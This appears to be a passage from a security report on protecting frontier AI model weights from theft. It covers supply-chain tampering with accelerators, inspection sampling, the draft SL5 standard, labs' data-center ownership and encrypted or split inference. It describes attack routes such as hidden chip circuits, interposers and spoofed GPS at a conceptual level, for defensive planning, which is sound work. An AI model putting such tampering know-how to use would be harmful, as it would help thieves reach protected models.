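Criminals also intercept AI hardware, but to steal it. Thieves took more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit between June and late October 2026, according to an NBC investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Their methods included hacking, phishing and faking GPS signals. In November, police in Oakland, California, confirmed that they were investigating a missing NVIDIA shipment as grand theft (Brink, 2026, *$11.4 million in NVIDIA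 hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*).

A stolen server never reaches the rack, so its theft threatens availability, not the secrecy of the weights. Thefts are still relevant to secrecy because anyone who can take over a truck can also open its boxes and let the delivery continue. There is no well-documented public case of someone doing this to an AI server. A lab might mistake such an interception for an ordinary delay, and faked GPS signals could hide the detour.

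### What identities and part lists can show

Electronic checks are much harder to fool than stickers. Three kinds are useful on arrival:

- **Device identity.** A valid attestation report shows that the vendor certified the chip and, if the factory sent the lab a list of identities, that it is one of the chips on the list.
- **Signed component list.** The server maker records the model and serial number of each part and signs the record. Software compares the list with the parts it finds on arrival, which can reveal a swap made after the maker signed.
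- **Authentication between parts.** The processor or another controller challenges each device to sign a random number and refuses to work with one that can't. This defeats a substitute that merely copies a serial number.

Cables, power regulators and ordinary memory modules normally have no cryptographic keys, so they can't be authenticated. An added component that only listens sends no signal that would expose it, and every genuine part around it still passes authentication. Checking parts against a signed list also can't detect anything that happened before the server maker created the list.

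Even a genuine accelerator could contain an altered circuit. Suppose a factory employee adds a few transistors that copy decryption keys to a hidden register. The chip passes its electrical tests, so NVIDIA gives it an identity key and a certificate. When the lab requests attestation, the chip correctly measures its unaltered firmware and signs the resulting hashes. The hidden circuit doesn't affect them, because they cover firmware and configuration, not transistors. Publishing the chip's design would not prevent this, since the factory could still depart from it.

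### Supply measures in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. Their draft applies existing NIST guidance to most of the supply chain and adds some requirements for accelerators:

- The lab keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continuously and buys from approved manufacturers.
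- Security requirements in contracts also bind relevant subcontractors, and the lab examines suppliers several steps further back.
- The lab uses several suppliers for critical parts where the market allows it.
- Suppliers screen staff who can reach hardware development environments or critical components.
- Chip vendors protect against tampering during design, manufacture and integration.
- Inspectors examine critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
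- The lab tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

The sample test checks whether memory isolation blocks access from the server, whether attestation produces valid proofs, and whether the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. It would detect a chip that lacks a promised feature or has it switched off. An accelerator with a dormant backdoor would probably pass, because the backdoor need not interfere with any of these functions. X-rays and material analysis are more likely to reveal an added component, but they can't show individual transistors on a modern chip.

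Using several suppliers helps less with accelerators than with simpler parts, because only a few companies can make accelerators. The draft mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry program as a possible source of some components, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors or the government cooperates.

### How many machines to inspect

The draft gives no sample size. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of the 10,000 accelerators in a delivery and the lab inspects 500 at random. Each altered unit has a 95 percent chance of not being inspected, so the chance that the lab misses all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. The lab therefore has only about a 40 percent chance of inspecting at least one altered unit.

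To raise that to 95 percent, the lab needs a sample size *n* for which (1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰ is 0.05. That is about 2,600 units, or roughly a quarter of the delivery. At one hour per unit, ten inspectors working 40 hours a week would need six and a half weeks.

| Altered units among 10,000 | Chance that 500 inspected units include one | Chance that 2,600 include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 95% |
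| 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

Sampling an altered unit helps only if the test recognizes the alteration. If there is an even chance that the test can detect this type of alteration, a sample of 2,600 has only about a 48 percent chance of exposing the attack. Inspecting more units hardly helps, because a test that misses a hidden circuit in one chip will probably miss it in all of them. The lab could measure how well its test works by mixing in units it has altered itself. A NIST workshop on semiconductor security highlighted a similar need for measurements based on reference data.

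The stage at which hardware is tampered with affects both how many units the lab must inspect and how hard the tampering is to recognize. A malicious change to the chip design is in every unit, so the lab needs to inspect only one, but the change would be very hard to recognize. An interposer fitted in a warehouse is much easier to recognize, but it may be in only one server, in which case the lab would have to inspect 95 percent of the delivery to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

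### What a tenant can demand

When the operator buys the hardware, the lab has no contract with the factory or the carrier, but it can still ask the operator for four things.

Purchase records should trace each server from its maker to the rack and include the signed component list and the name of everyone who stored or carried the server. The server maker should send the list directly to the lab, because a dishonest operator could edit its own copy.

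**Sealed transport** makes secret tampering harder. The factory should send the seal numbers and photographs separately from the shipment. An electronic tamper switch is better than a seal alone if it keeps working without outside power and the lab can verify its record. A GPS track helps but is poor evidence by itself because thieves can fake the signals.

**A right to inspect** lets the lab open servers before it releases any keys to them. The lab should wait until after delivery to choose which servers to open, and give no warning, because the smuggling case shows how an inspected party might prepare. Replacement parts, such as GPUs, need the same inspection because they come through the same supply chain.

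**Random allocation** makes it harder for an attacker to target the lab. The operator gives the lab the device identities of all suitable servers in stock. The lab then draws its servers at random and checks their identities after installation. If the lab takes 1,000 of 10,000 servers, a single altered server has a 10 percent chance of reaching it. An attacker who wanted a 95 percent chance of getting at least one altered server into the lab would have to alter about 29, and a random inspection of 500 servers from the whole stock would have a 77 percent chance of including at least one of those.

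Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* similarly requires that nobody be able to target a particular user of the service without attempting to compromise the whole system, even by attacking servers in the supply chain. Random allocation protects a lab less well than it protects Apple's users, because one altered Apple server would expose only the requests it handled, while each server in the running example holds the entire model.

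Apple takes high-resolution images of the components in its own servers before sealing each machine and activating a tamper switch, according to a statement quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*. Several Apple teams check the servers again at the data center while an outside observer monitors them.

Apple has less control over the machines it uses at Google Cloud, so that arrangement is a closer precedent for a lab. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple can add entries to the ledger but can't change old ones without detection. For components that could leak user data, software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. These measures should make it harder to swap a machine or forge its software report, but a machine altered before it was first recorded could still get into the ledger.

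### What stays with the manufacturer

With all four measures in place, the lab's trust in carriers, warehouses and the operator's purchasing staff is "narrowed" for secrecy. Trust in the companies that design and make the chips is "remaining", because the lab can't inspect the circuits in the accelerators it uses. If the lab bought the servers itself, it would have more control over shipping, but the chips would still come from the same factories.

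*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that several layers of standard security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure. A hidden circuit still needs a way to send out what it collects. A strict cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of weights but not of a decryption key. However, a chip factory that stole the key could normally use it only with help from someone who has the encrypted weights, such as the operator.

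## Whether owning the data center leaves less to trust

A lab could run its own data center to avoid depending on an operator. Whether it would then have less to trust depends on which measure it uses: the number of organizations that can reach its weights, the number of people who can, the amount of code that protects the weights, or the chance that someone steals them in a given year. The chance of theft matters most, and it can rise while the other three fall.

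Suppose 2,000 employees of a cloud company could steal a lab's model weights, but strict controls hold each one's chance of doing so to one in a million per year. The chance of a theft is then about 0.2 percent a year. If the lab moves to its own site, only 50 people could steal the weights, but weaker controls leave each with a one in 10,000 chance per year. The chance of a theft rises to about 0.5 percent a year, more than double, even though the lab trusts far fewer people. These numbers are invented, and some other numbers would favor the lab's own site.

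A data center that serves only one lab needs no billing system, customer support tools or barriers between customers, so it could run much less code than a cloud. But the lab would have to write some of that code itself, and the new code would not have been tested by years of use.

### Who owns and runs the frontier clusters

A lab can own the building, own the servers or run the servers, and few labs do all three. Running the servers matters most for secrecy, because an administrator may be able to read the weights without owning the building or the servers. An investor who owns the building but has no access to it can't read them.

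Anthropic rents nearly everything. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It has also promised at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Google's share is about $121 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is about $45 billion. Further deals, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, let it use NVIDIA GPUs that SpaceX owns.

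Anthropic is adding data center sites under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will obtain the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. The word "own" is therefore misleading in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which describes Anthropic as essentially setting up its own data centers. The first site opened in 2026, and Anthropic names the GPU cloud company Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

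Ownership at the Fluidstack sites is split among several parties. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* counts five data centers, for which five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Google designed the TPUs and that a separate financing vehicle bought them and leases them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) announced that Theseus Infrastructure, a later venture it co-owns, will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic. Anthropic will not own, build or fund them, as Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

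OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, had a similar split in 2025. The developer Crusoe built it, and Oracle supplied and ran the servers. By the end of that year OpenAI had also signed cloud contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave.

The other three labs belong to companies that run their own infrastructure. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told investors its data centers have enough capacity for its own models and its customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Google DeepMind uses Google's data centers and TPUs. Meta runs most of its own servers but rents many of the buildings, and Dina reports that the company has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet.

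| Lab and site | Owns the building | Owns the accelerators | Runs the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in three large clouds | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Anthropic, at SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Probably SpaceX |
| Anthropic, at Fluidstack sites | Fluidstack's landlords | Financing vehicle | Fluidstack runs the site; server administration not public |
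| OpenAI, at Abilene (2025) | Crusoe and its investors | Oracle | Oracle |
| xAI | Mostly SpaceX | Mostly SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly Google | Google | Google |
| Meta | Meta or its landlords | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta |

The gap in the Fluidstack row matters because the site resembles a leased bare-metal cluster if Fluidstack's staff hold the BMC passwords and install the firmware, but is closer to colocation if Anthropic's staff do. Some rented clusters have two operators. SF Compute, a GPU cloud, asks for standing administrative access to clusters it runs on other companies' hardware, so a lab renting one might have to trust both companies.

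A new site also doesn't shorten the list of companies Anthropic has to trust if the same weights still run in rented clouds. Anthropic would have to keep a model out of those clouds to stop trusting them with it. That is hard for a public product but feasible for an unreleased model used only by the lab's researchers.

### Tenancy, cage and self-run site compared

In this comparison, a self-run site is one where the lab controls the building and employs the server administrators. The last column shows how moving there from an ordinary cloud tenancy would affect the lab's secrecy.

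| Possible source of a theft | Cloud tenancy | Colocation cage | Self-run site | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server administrators | Operator's | Lab's | Lab's | Moved |
| Control plane and identity system | Operator's | Lab's | Lab's | Moved |
| Key custodians | Operator's or lab's | Lab's | Lab's | Moved, if the operator held the key |
| Guards | Operator's | Landlord's, plus any the lab adds | Lab's or a contractor's | Moved |
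| Repair staff | Operator's and vendors' | Lab's and vendors' | Lab's and vendors' | Partly moved |
| Other customers | Share the control plane and often the hardware | Share the building | None | Removed |
| Chip vendors and firmware authors | Same companies | Same companies | Same companies | Remaining |
| Factories | Same companies | Same companies | Same companies | Remaining |

Owning the data center removes the operator's staff and control plane from the lab's TCB, but the lab has to replace them with its own administrators and its own system for creating machines and accounts. Its administrators could copy the weights as easily as the operator's could.

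Owning the data center most clearly removes other customers from what the operator has to trust. The Entra ID flaw of 2025 let an attacker cross from one customer's directory into another's, and a control plane with only one customer has no such boundary.

A tenant that already uses confidential computing and its own key service gains less from owning the data center. It no longer trusts the operator's control plane for secrecy, and it trusts the hypervisor for much less. The main benefit of running its own site is physical control of the machines. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop physical attacks on their processors, but the tenant could use its own guards to protect against them. It should still keep confidential computing switched on, because the same hardware limits what its own administrators can do.

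Owning the data center improves availability more. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. An operator could not evict a lab that owned its site, though the lab would still depend on its power supply and on vendors for spare parts.

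### Contractors at an owned site

No lab builds a data center with only its own employees. Anthropic (2025) expected its first projects with Fluidstack, in Texas and New York, to create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. Most of these workers would never need to touch a server, but an electrician can run an extra cable through a wall before the guards arrive, and an inspection of the finished servers won't find it.

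Outsiders return after construction for repairs and maintenance. The server maker may send its own engineers to replace a board, and other contractors maintain the cooling that runs through the racks. A lab that outsources this work to a site manager gives that manager much of the physical access an outside operator would have had. To avoid that, the lab needs enough engineers of its own to do the work nearest the servers and supervise the rest.

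### A lab whose parent designs the chips

Google DeepMind depends on fewer companies than any lab that rents its data centers. Google designs the accelerators, writes much of their software and runs the data centers. It also owns DeepMind, so asking whether DeepMind can exclude Google as a company makes little sense. The danger is an employee or hacker inside Google, who could reach both the chip-signing keys and the servers by crossing from one part of the company to another. When the vendor and the operator are separate companies, an attacker normally has to break into both.

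Large companies also have many insiders. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. The engineer stole documents, not weights, but did so at a company that many regard as a leader in security.

Anthropic's position differs from DeepMind's even when both use TPUs. In Google's cloud, Anthropic relies on a competitor to both design the chips and operate them. At a Fluidstack site, Google still designs the TPUs, but a different company runs the building. This arrangement involves more companies, but it probably makes theft by a Google insider harder because Google's staff no longer control the data center.

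### Origin and status of the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard is the most detailed public attempt to describe a site that could resist the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, works with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit whose chief executive is on the team, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and people from colocation companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from OpenAI and Fluidstack, among others, but say that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

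Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and aims to let a lab switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls. The full version will build on IL6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information.

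The draft is voluntary, and no outside body checks compliance. The lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies each site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

Official guidance is less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), treats operators, tenants and model owners as jointly responsible for security in shared data centers. But the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the building, the staff and the supply chain are outside the draft's scope. A lab with its own site can't simply rely on older standards either, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* looks for places where their assumptions fail at single-owner training sites.

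### Rules for buildings, staff and networks

Protected systems must be in a hardened area built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, and the rules ban windows unless safety codes require them. If protected material isn't locked in an approved container, as in a room of running servers, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

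The lab sorts its staff positions into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level, the custodians, may enter the hardened area unescorted, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Custodians fill in a private version of the government's background form, sit for interviews, accept intensive monitoring and repeat the screening every 13 months. At least one custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

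Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited and that labs may need the government's help. But Thiergart argued in the talk that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that labs depend heavily on foreign staff. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program that would work on personnel security along with hardware, software and facilities.

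The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, each protected by two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. The sites can include offices, which is useful because, as Thiergart notes, few engineers want to move to the desert to be near the servers. But each office has to meet the same physical security rules as the data center.

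Within this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, isolated groups of systems that run only approved, signed software. Each enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

The draft gives no figure for the limit. RAND's example for SL5 is 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, a thief would need 20 months to take the running example's terabyte of weights. If a lab runs the same model in ten enclaves with that limit on each, a thief who controlled all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in two months. The lab should therefore set one limit for all the copies together.

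Thiergart and colleagues say these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. Researchers could send less data out of the enclave by first removing the model's reasoning text from its answers. A site with no outside connection also can't serve customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research and would get the most value from using its model internally.

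### Which rules an operator could meet

| Requirement | Could an operator meet it? | What the lab should control |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened building | Yes, with a dedicated room or building | Inspection during construction |
| Each enclave in one building | Yes | Its own record of where each server is |
| No outside network | Only at a dedicated site with no remote administration | Inspection of every cable that leaves |
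| Vetted staff in pairs | Yes, if the lab can reject people | At least one person in each pair |
| Cap on outbound data | Yes | The device that enforces the cap |
| Approved software only | Yes | The signing keys |

The network rule is enough to disqualify an ordinary cloud region, because customers and the operator's engineers administer it from outside. A dedicated site could meet every rule in the table. IL6, a standard for cloud companies, also suggests that high security is compatible with renting. However, the US government can give an operator's staff security clearances and prosecute those who leak its secrets. A lab has only a contract, so it needs its own people and equipment at the points in the last column.

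Thiergart and colleagues have not yet determined whether a weight enclave must have its own rack, room or building. If a rack or room is enough, a well-guarded colocation site might qualify. Otherwise, the lab will have to lease or own a whole building.

### The case for a large cloud

Large clouds have had years to remove dangerous functions that a new site would probably start with. AWS's Nitro servers, for example, have no administrator login to the host. A lab opening its first site is more likely to buy standard servers, each with a BMC and an unrestricted administrator account.

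Cloud providers also learn about flaws earlier. Google Cloud, for example, had protected its machines against the Fabricked attack by the day AMD announced the flaw. A lab with its own servers might receive the same fix in a routine BIOS update without learning that it was urgent. Google's engineers also found several of the worst TDX flaws, which few labs have the staff to do.

Moving from a cloud to a lab's own data center could also make a weaker security team responsible for more systems, since the reported reviews rate OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than SL3.

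### The case for a self-run site

Older infrastructure also carries risks. The signing key that Storm-0558 stole was an old one that Microsoft had failed to retire on schedule. A new site has no such outdated keys, at least at first.

A single-purpose site can also leave out live migration, customer support access and perhaps the hypervisor. Thiergart argues that labs can reach SL5 only by making their systems radically simpler, because each added component gives attackers more to exploit. A cloud company can't simplify this far while thousands of customers depend on its features.

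The labs' modest security ratings count less against ownership than they first appear to. A lab's employees and build systems can expose the weights wherever the model runs. Let *c* be the yearly chance of a theft through these and other parts common to both arrangements, such as the chips. Let *o* be the chance of a theft through the operator, and *s* the chance through the team and systems the lab adds to run its own site. If the routes are independent, the total risks are:

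- Renting: 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *o*)
- Self-run: 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)

Ownership therefore lowers the risk only if *s* is smaller than *o*. With *c* at 10 percent, *o* at 2 percent and *s* at 1 percent, the total risk falls from 11.8 to 10.9 percent. Halving the risk from infrastructure barely helps this lab, which would do better to spend the money on its own staff controls and software. Ownership makes more sense if *c* is low or the lab has a particular reason to fear its operator, such as direct competition.

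A self-run site is probably the better choice for a few highly valuable models that serve no outside customers. For a model that millions of people use, a large cloud with confidential computing and a separate key service is probably safer than a lab's first attempt at running everything itself.

### Evidence that would settle it

A record of no known thefts would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If a lab ran five sites for four years without detecting a theft, the risk could still be as high as 14 percent per site per year, since even at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of no thefts in 20 site-years. Someone might also have stolen the weights without being noticed.

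Staged attacks would reveal more. The lab could put worthless files the size of its weights in a rented cluster and in a self-run one, then give the same team of testers the same time and budget to steal them from each. Some testers should play bribed technicians and administrators, because remote hacking alone would miss much of the difference between the two clusters. Thiergart suggests that the government support such tests by intelligence agencies, which would more closely resemble the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

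The lab should also compare monthly figures: how many people could reach readable weights, how long urgent firmware fixes take to reach every server, and how often someone repairs a server without a qualified escort. If an operator won't provide these figures, the lab has reason to assume the worst about *o*. Anthropic is unusually well placed to make the comparison because it already uses large clouds, a competitor's clusters and dedicated sites.

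## The argument that some trust cannot be removed

A lab depends on its chip makers whether it rents a cloud or runs its own site. It is possible to argue that this will always be so, and that a lab on rented machines must also trust the operator to some degree. The argument has five premises:

1. Useful computation needs the weights in readable form somewhere.
2. That place is a physical device that someone else made.
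3. A remote lab knows the device only through keys that the maker installed.
4. Whoever holds the device can attack it, given time and tools.
5. Whoever supplies the power and network can always stop the work.

If all five premises hold, the lab's TCB always contains the maker of the device and, to some degree, its holder. The first four premises concern secrecy, and the second through fourth depend on the first, because a device that never contains readable weights can't leak them. The fifth concerns availability and doesn't depend on the others.

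The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the lab can't check a device well enough to do without trusting its maker. This is true of modern accelerators, because inspecting their circuits destroys them.

"Irreducible" can mean three things here. Trust is irreducible in principle if no invention could remove it. It is irreducible with today's products if nobody sells anything that would remove it. It is irreducible at an acceptable price if a remedy exists but would cost a lab far more than the protection is worth.

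### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. A lab could therefore encrypt its weights on its own machine, send them to the operator, and decrypt only the model's answers. The weights would be readable only on the lab's machine.

The method was very slow until recently. *CryptoTensors* (2025) put the time for a single pass through a model of about 100 million parameters at several minutes. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., November 2026) reported 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU for BERT-Base, a model of about that size.

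The largest of these recent tests use Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took 1.61 minutes to generate each token on one A100. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds 1.5 to 2.1 times those of Cachemir. Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds on one H100 just to read a 128-token prompt. That step took 25.3 seconds on eight H100s in a test by You and colleagues.

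However, these systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. This protects users from the operator, but it doesn't stop the operator from stealing a lab's model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypting the weights as the other common arrangement and says the choice affects speed.

Encrypting the weights would probably be much slower. Multiplying a readable prompt by encrypted weights gives an encrypted result, so every later layer has to multiply two encrypted values. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that such multiplications take substantially more computation than other operations. Memory would be a problem too. In Cachemir, the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model already take up hundreds of gigabytes in the format the method needs, and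 encrypting them would roughly double that.

The running example has 125 times as many parameters, so if Cachemir's time grew in proportion, each token would take more than three hours, even with readable weights. These figures also cover only inference. A lab that trains on rented machines exposes its weights to them before it has a finished model to encrypt.

### Splitting the weights between operators

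Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the underlying data. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a secret is the sum of several random-looking shares.

Suppose *W* is the table of weights in one layer. The lab generates a random table *W*₁, computes *W*₂ = *W* − *W*₁, and gives the two shares to different operators. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so neither share alone reveals anything about *W*. For an input *x*, one operator computes *W*₁*x* and the other *W*₂*x*, and the two results add up to *Wx*.

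This takes little computation but is not secure, because the operator can work out the weights from the inputs and outputs. If the layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, an operator that sees 4,096 independent inputs and the matching outputs can solve for *W* with ordinary algebra, so a few thousand tokens of text could be enough.

The lab therefore has to split *x* into shares as well. The product then includes *W*₁*x*₂ and *W*₂*x*₁, and neither operator has both factors of either term. To compute them safely, the operators need random data prepared in advance and must exchange messages at every layer. Steps other than multiplication need still more messages.

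Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, ran a 64-token pass of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 10.6 seconds on two servers with one GPU each. The pass used up 160 gigabytes of single-use keys. They treat the weights as public by default, but their method also works with split weights. A dealer prepares the keys and could unmask the data by colluding with either server. The lab could act as the dealer, but it would have to deliver new keys for every pass.

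*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems that use these methods. The largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. Tests on larger models either used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token, or encrypted only part of the computation. The table gives the paper's projections of the time per token for larger models.

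| Method | Measured, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties with keys from a dealer | 23 to 38 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Three servers | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, partly homomorphic | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
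| Homomorphic, one request | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

The rows are only loosely comparable because the top row excludes the time to prepare and deliver the keys, and the homomorphic rows come from an older system than Cachemir. Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model generates a token in tens of milliseconds, so Das and colleagues estimate a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

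If the top row's trend held up to one trillion parameters, each token would take about 12 minutes and use about 9 terabytes of one-time keys. A 500-token answer would take about four days. Of the 62 systems, 55 also assume that every party follows the protocol. A lab that fears active cheating by its operators would need a stronger and slower version.

Even with a fast version, the lab would still have to trust the operators not to collude. If each operator had an independent 1 percent chance per year of giving up its share, a thief would have a 0.01 percent chance of getting both. But the operators might run the same NVIDIA firmware or answer to the same government. If such a common cause had even a 0.1 percent chance of exposing both shares, the total risk would be about 0.11 percent, almost all of it from the common cause.

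Faster ways of splitting a model protect less of it. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in a processor enclave and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU, which takes about twice as long as using the GPU alone. The operator can still read whatever is on the GPU. Some schemes shuffle the weights instead of encrypting them, but Das and colleagues cite an attack that recovered weights protected this way.

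Integrity is easier to protect than secrecy. In *Maverick* (2026), a user's computer verifies the answer from a server, so the user can detect a wrong answer without trusting the server's hardware. In one test, the server sent about 13.8 megabytes of intermediate results per token, which took 0.12 seconds over an ordinary connection. This check does not stop the operator from copying the weights.

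### Chips and keys of the lab's own

A lab that designs its own accelerator no longer has to trust an outside designer, but it still has to trust the factory, the memory makers and the companies that write chip-design software. To make premise 2 false, the lab would need its own factory and, strictly speaking, its own factory equipment. It would then have to trust the many new employees who did this work.

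Premise 3 is easier to overcome. Lab staff could visit the data center and install the lab's own key in each device, if the device allows it, so that a stolen vendor key would no longer be enough to impersonate a device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the service provider to guarantee that the hardware's root-of-trust key has not leaked. But a cloud company that buys its processors from Intel can't easily guarantee that no key leaked from Intel's factory, so a lab should prefer its own key where possible.

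The lab's key would still be inside circuits the maker designed, and a malicious or flawed chip could leak it. The key lets the lab confirm that it is talking to the device its staff visited, but that device may still be unsafe. The maker therefore stays in the TCB even though premise 3 is false.

Using several vendors doesn't remove the need to trust the chip maker either, if each vendor's chip handles readable weights. A design like Ascend-CC still leaves one vendor whose chip does. To avoid depending on any single maker, the lab would have to split the weights into secret shares, put them on different makers' chips, and accept the slowdowns described above.

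Homomorphic encryption could reduce the amount of trusted hardware further, because the lab would need it only to encrypt the weights and decrypt the answers. A small device could do both, and the lab might build it from older, simpler chips whose circuits are large enough to inspect under a microscope. The lab would still have to trust that the chips it used matched the ones it destroyed for inspection, but that is a much smaller assumption than trusting an entire cluster of accelerators.

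### Hardware that erases its secrets

Banks and armed forces already give secret keys to people they don't fully trust, by storing the keys in tamper-responding modules. A mesh of fine wires surrounds the module's processor and memory. Drilling or cutting through the mesh breaks a wire, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the keys. Other sensors react to unusual voltages and to unusual temperatures, since chilled memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power.

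This changes premise 4 because a failed attack destroys what the attacker wanted. Suppose each attack on a sealed server has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and the operator holds 100 servers with the same weights. If the lab ignores the alarms, the operator can attack every server and has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the lab withdraws its keys and has every other server erase its weights after the first alarm, the chance stays close to 5 percent. The lab therefore needs a way to notice when a sealed server stops communicating and a rule for what to do next.

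Accelerators are much harder to seal than key modules, for three reasons:

- **Size.** A key module is often a single plug-in card, and it has to erase only a few short keys. An AI server has far more surface to protect and a terabyte of weights to make unreadable. Encrypting the GPU's memory would help, because the server could then erase just the memory key, but current GPUs keep the weights unencrypted there.
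- **Heat.** A key module uses a few tens of watts, which can escape through a solid case. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts and needs a strong flow of air or liquid through the enclosure. Liquid cooling is probably easier to protect, since two pipes need smaller openings than a row of fans.
- **Repair.** If 5 percent of GPUs fail each year, a sealed server with eight has a 34 percent chance of losing at least one. Nobody at the data center could replace it without setting off the alarm.

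The repair problem looks expensive but solvable. If the enclosure holds ten GPUs and only eight are in use, the chance of having fewer than eight working GPUs after a year falls to about 1 percent. The lab would pay for 25 percent more GPUs and also need spares for other parts that fail. The tamperproof device that RAND proposed for SL5 would need this kind of enclosure.

No seal can rule out every attack, since its designers can only test it against the ones they think of. The lab would also have to trust the company that made the seal. Without a seal, a lab relies on weaker assumptions. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026), for example, assumes an attacker with physical access to the server but still treats the GPU's memory as trusted because it is inside the chip package. TEE.fail showed how quickly assumptions about the difficulty of physical attacks can go out of date.

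### Stopping the work and stealing the weights

Nothing in the server can prevent the operator from cutting the power, so premise 5 is true in every sense. But the premise doesn't support the conclusion that an operator can steal the weights. Lee and colleagues exclude denial of service from confidential model serving because it harms availability, not confidentiality.

The remedy for an unreliable operator is to have more than one. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point to blockchains, which many computers run jointly. They write that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, but that blockchains don't provide confidentiality by themselves.

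A lab that copies its model to more operators faces the same conflict. Suppose each of three operators is down 1 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, all independently. All three would be down at once only 0.0001 percent of the time, but the chance of a leak would rise to almost 3 percent a year. A lab that cares most about secrecy should use fewer operators and accept more outages.

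An operator could also use outages to help with a theft. Each restart makes the lab send the decryption key again, which gives an attacker another chance to capture it during loading. The lab's key service should therefore limit how often it releases keys to the same server and alert staff to unexplained restarts.

### Which premises hold

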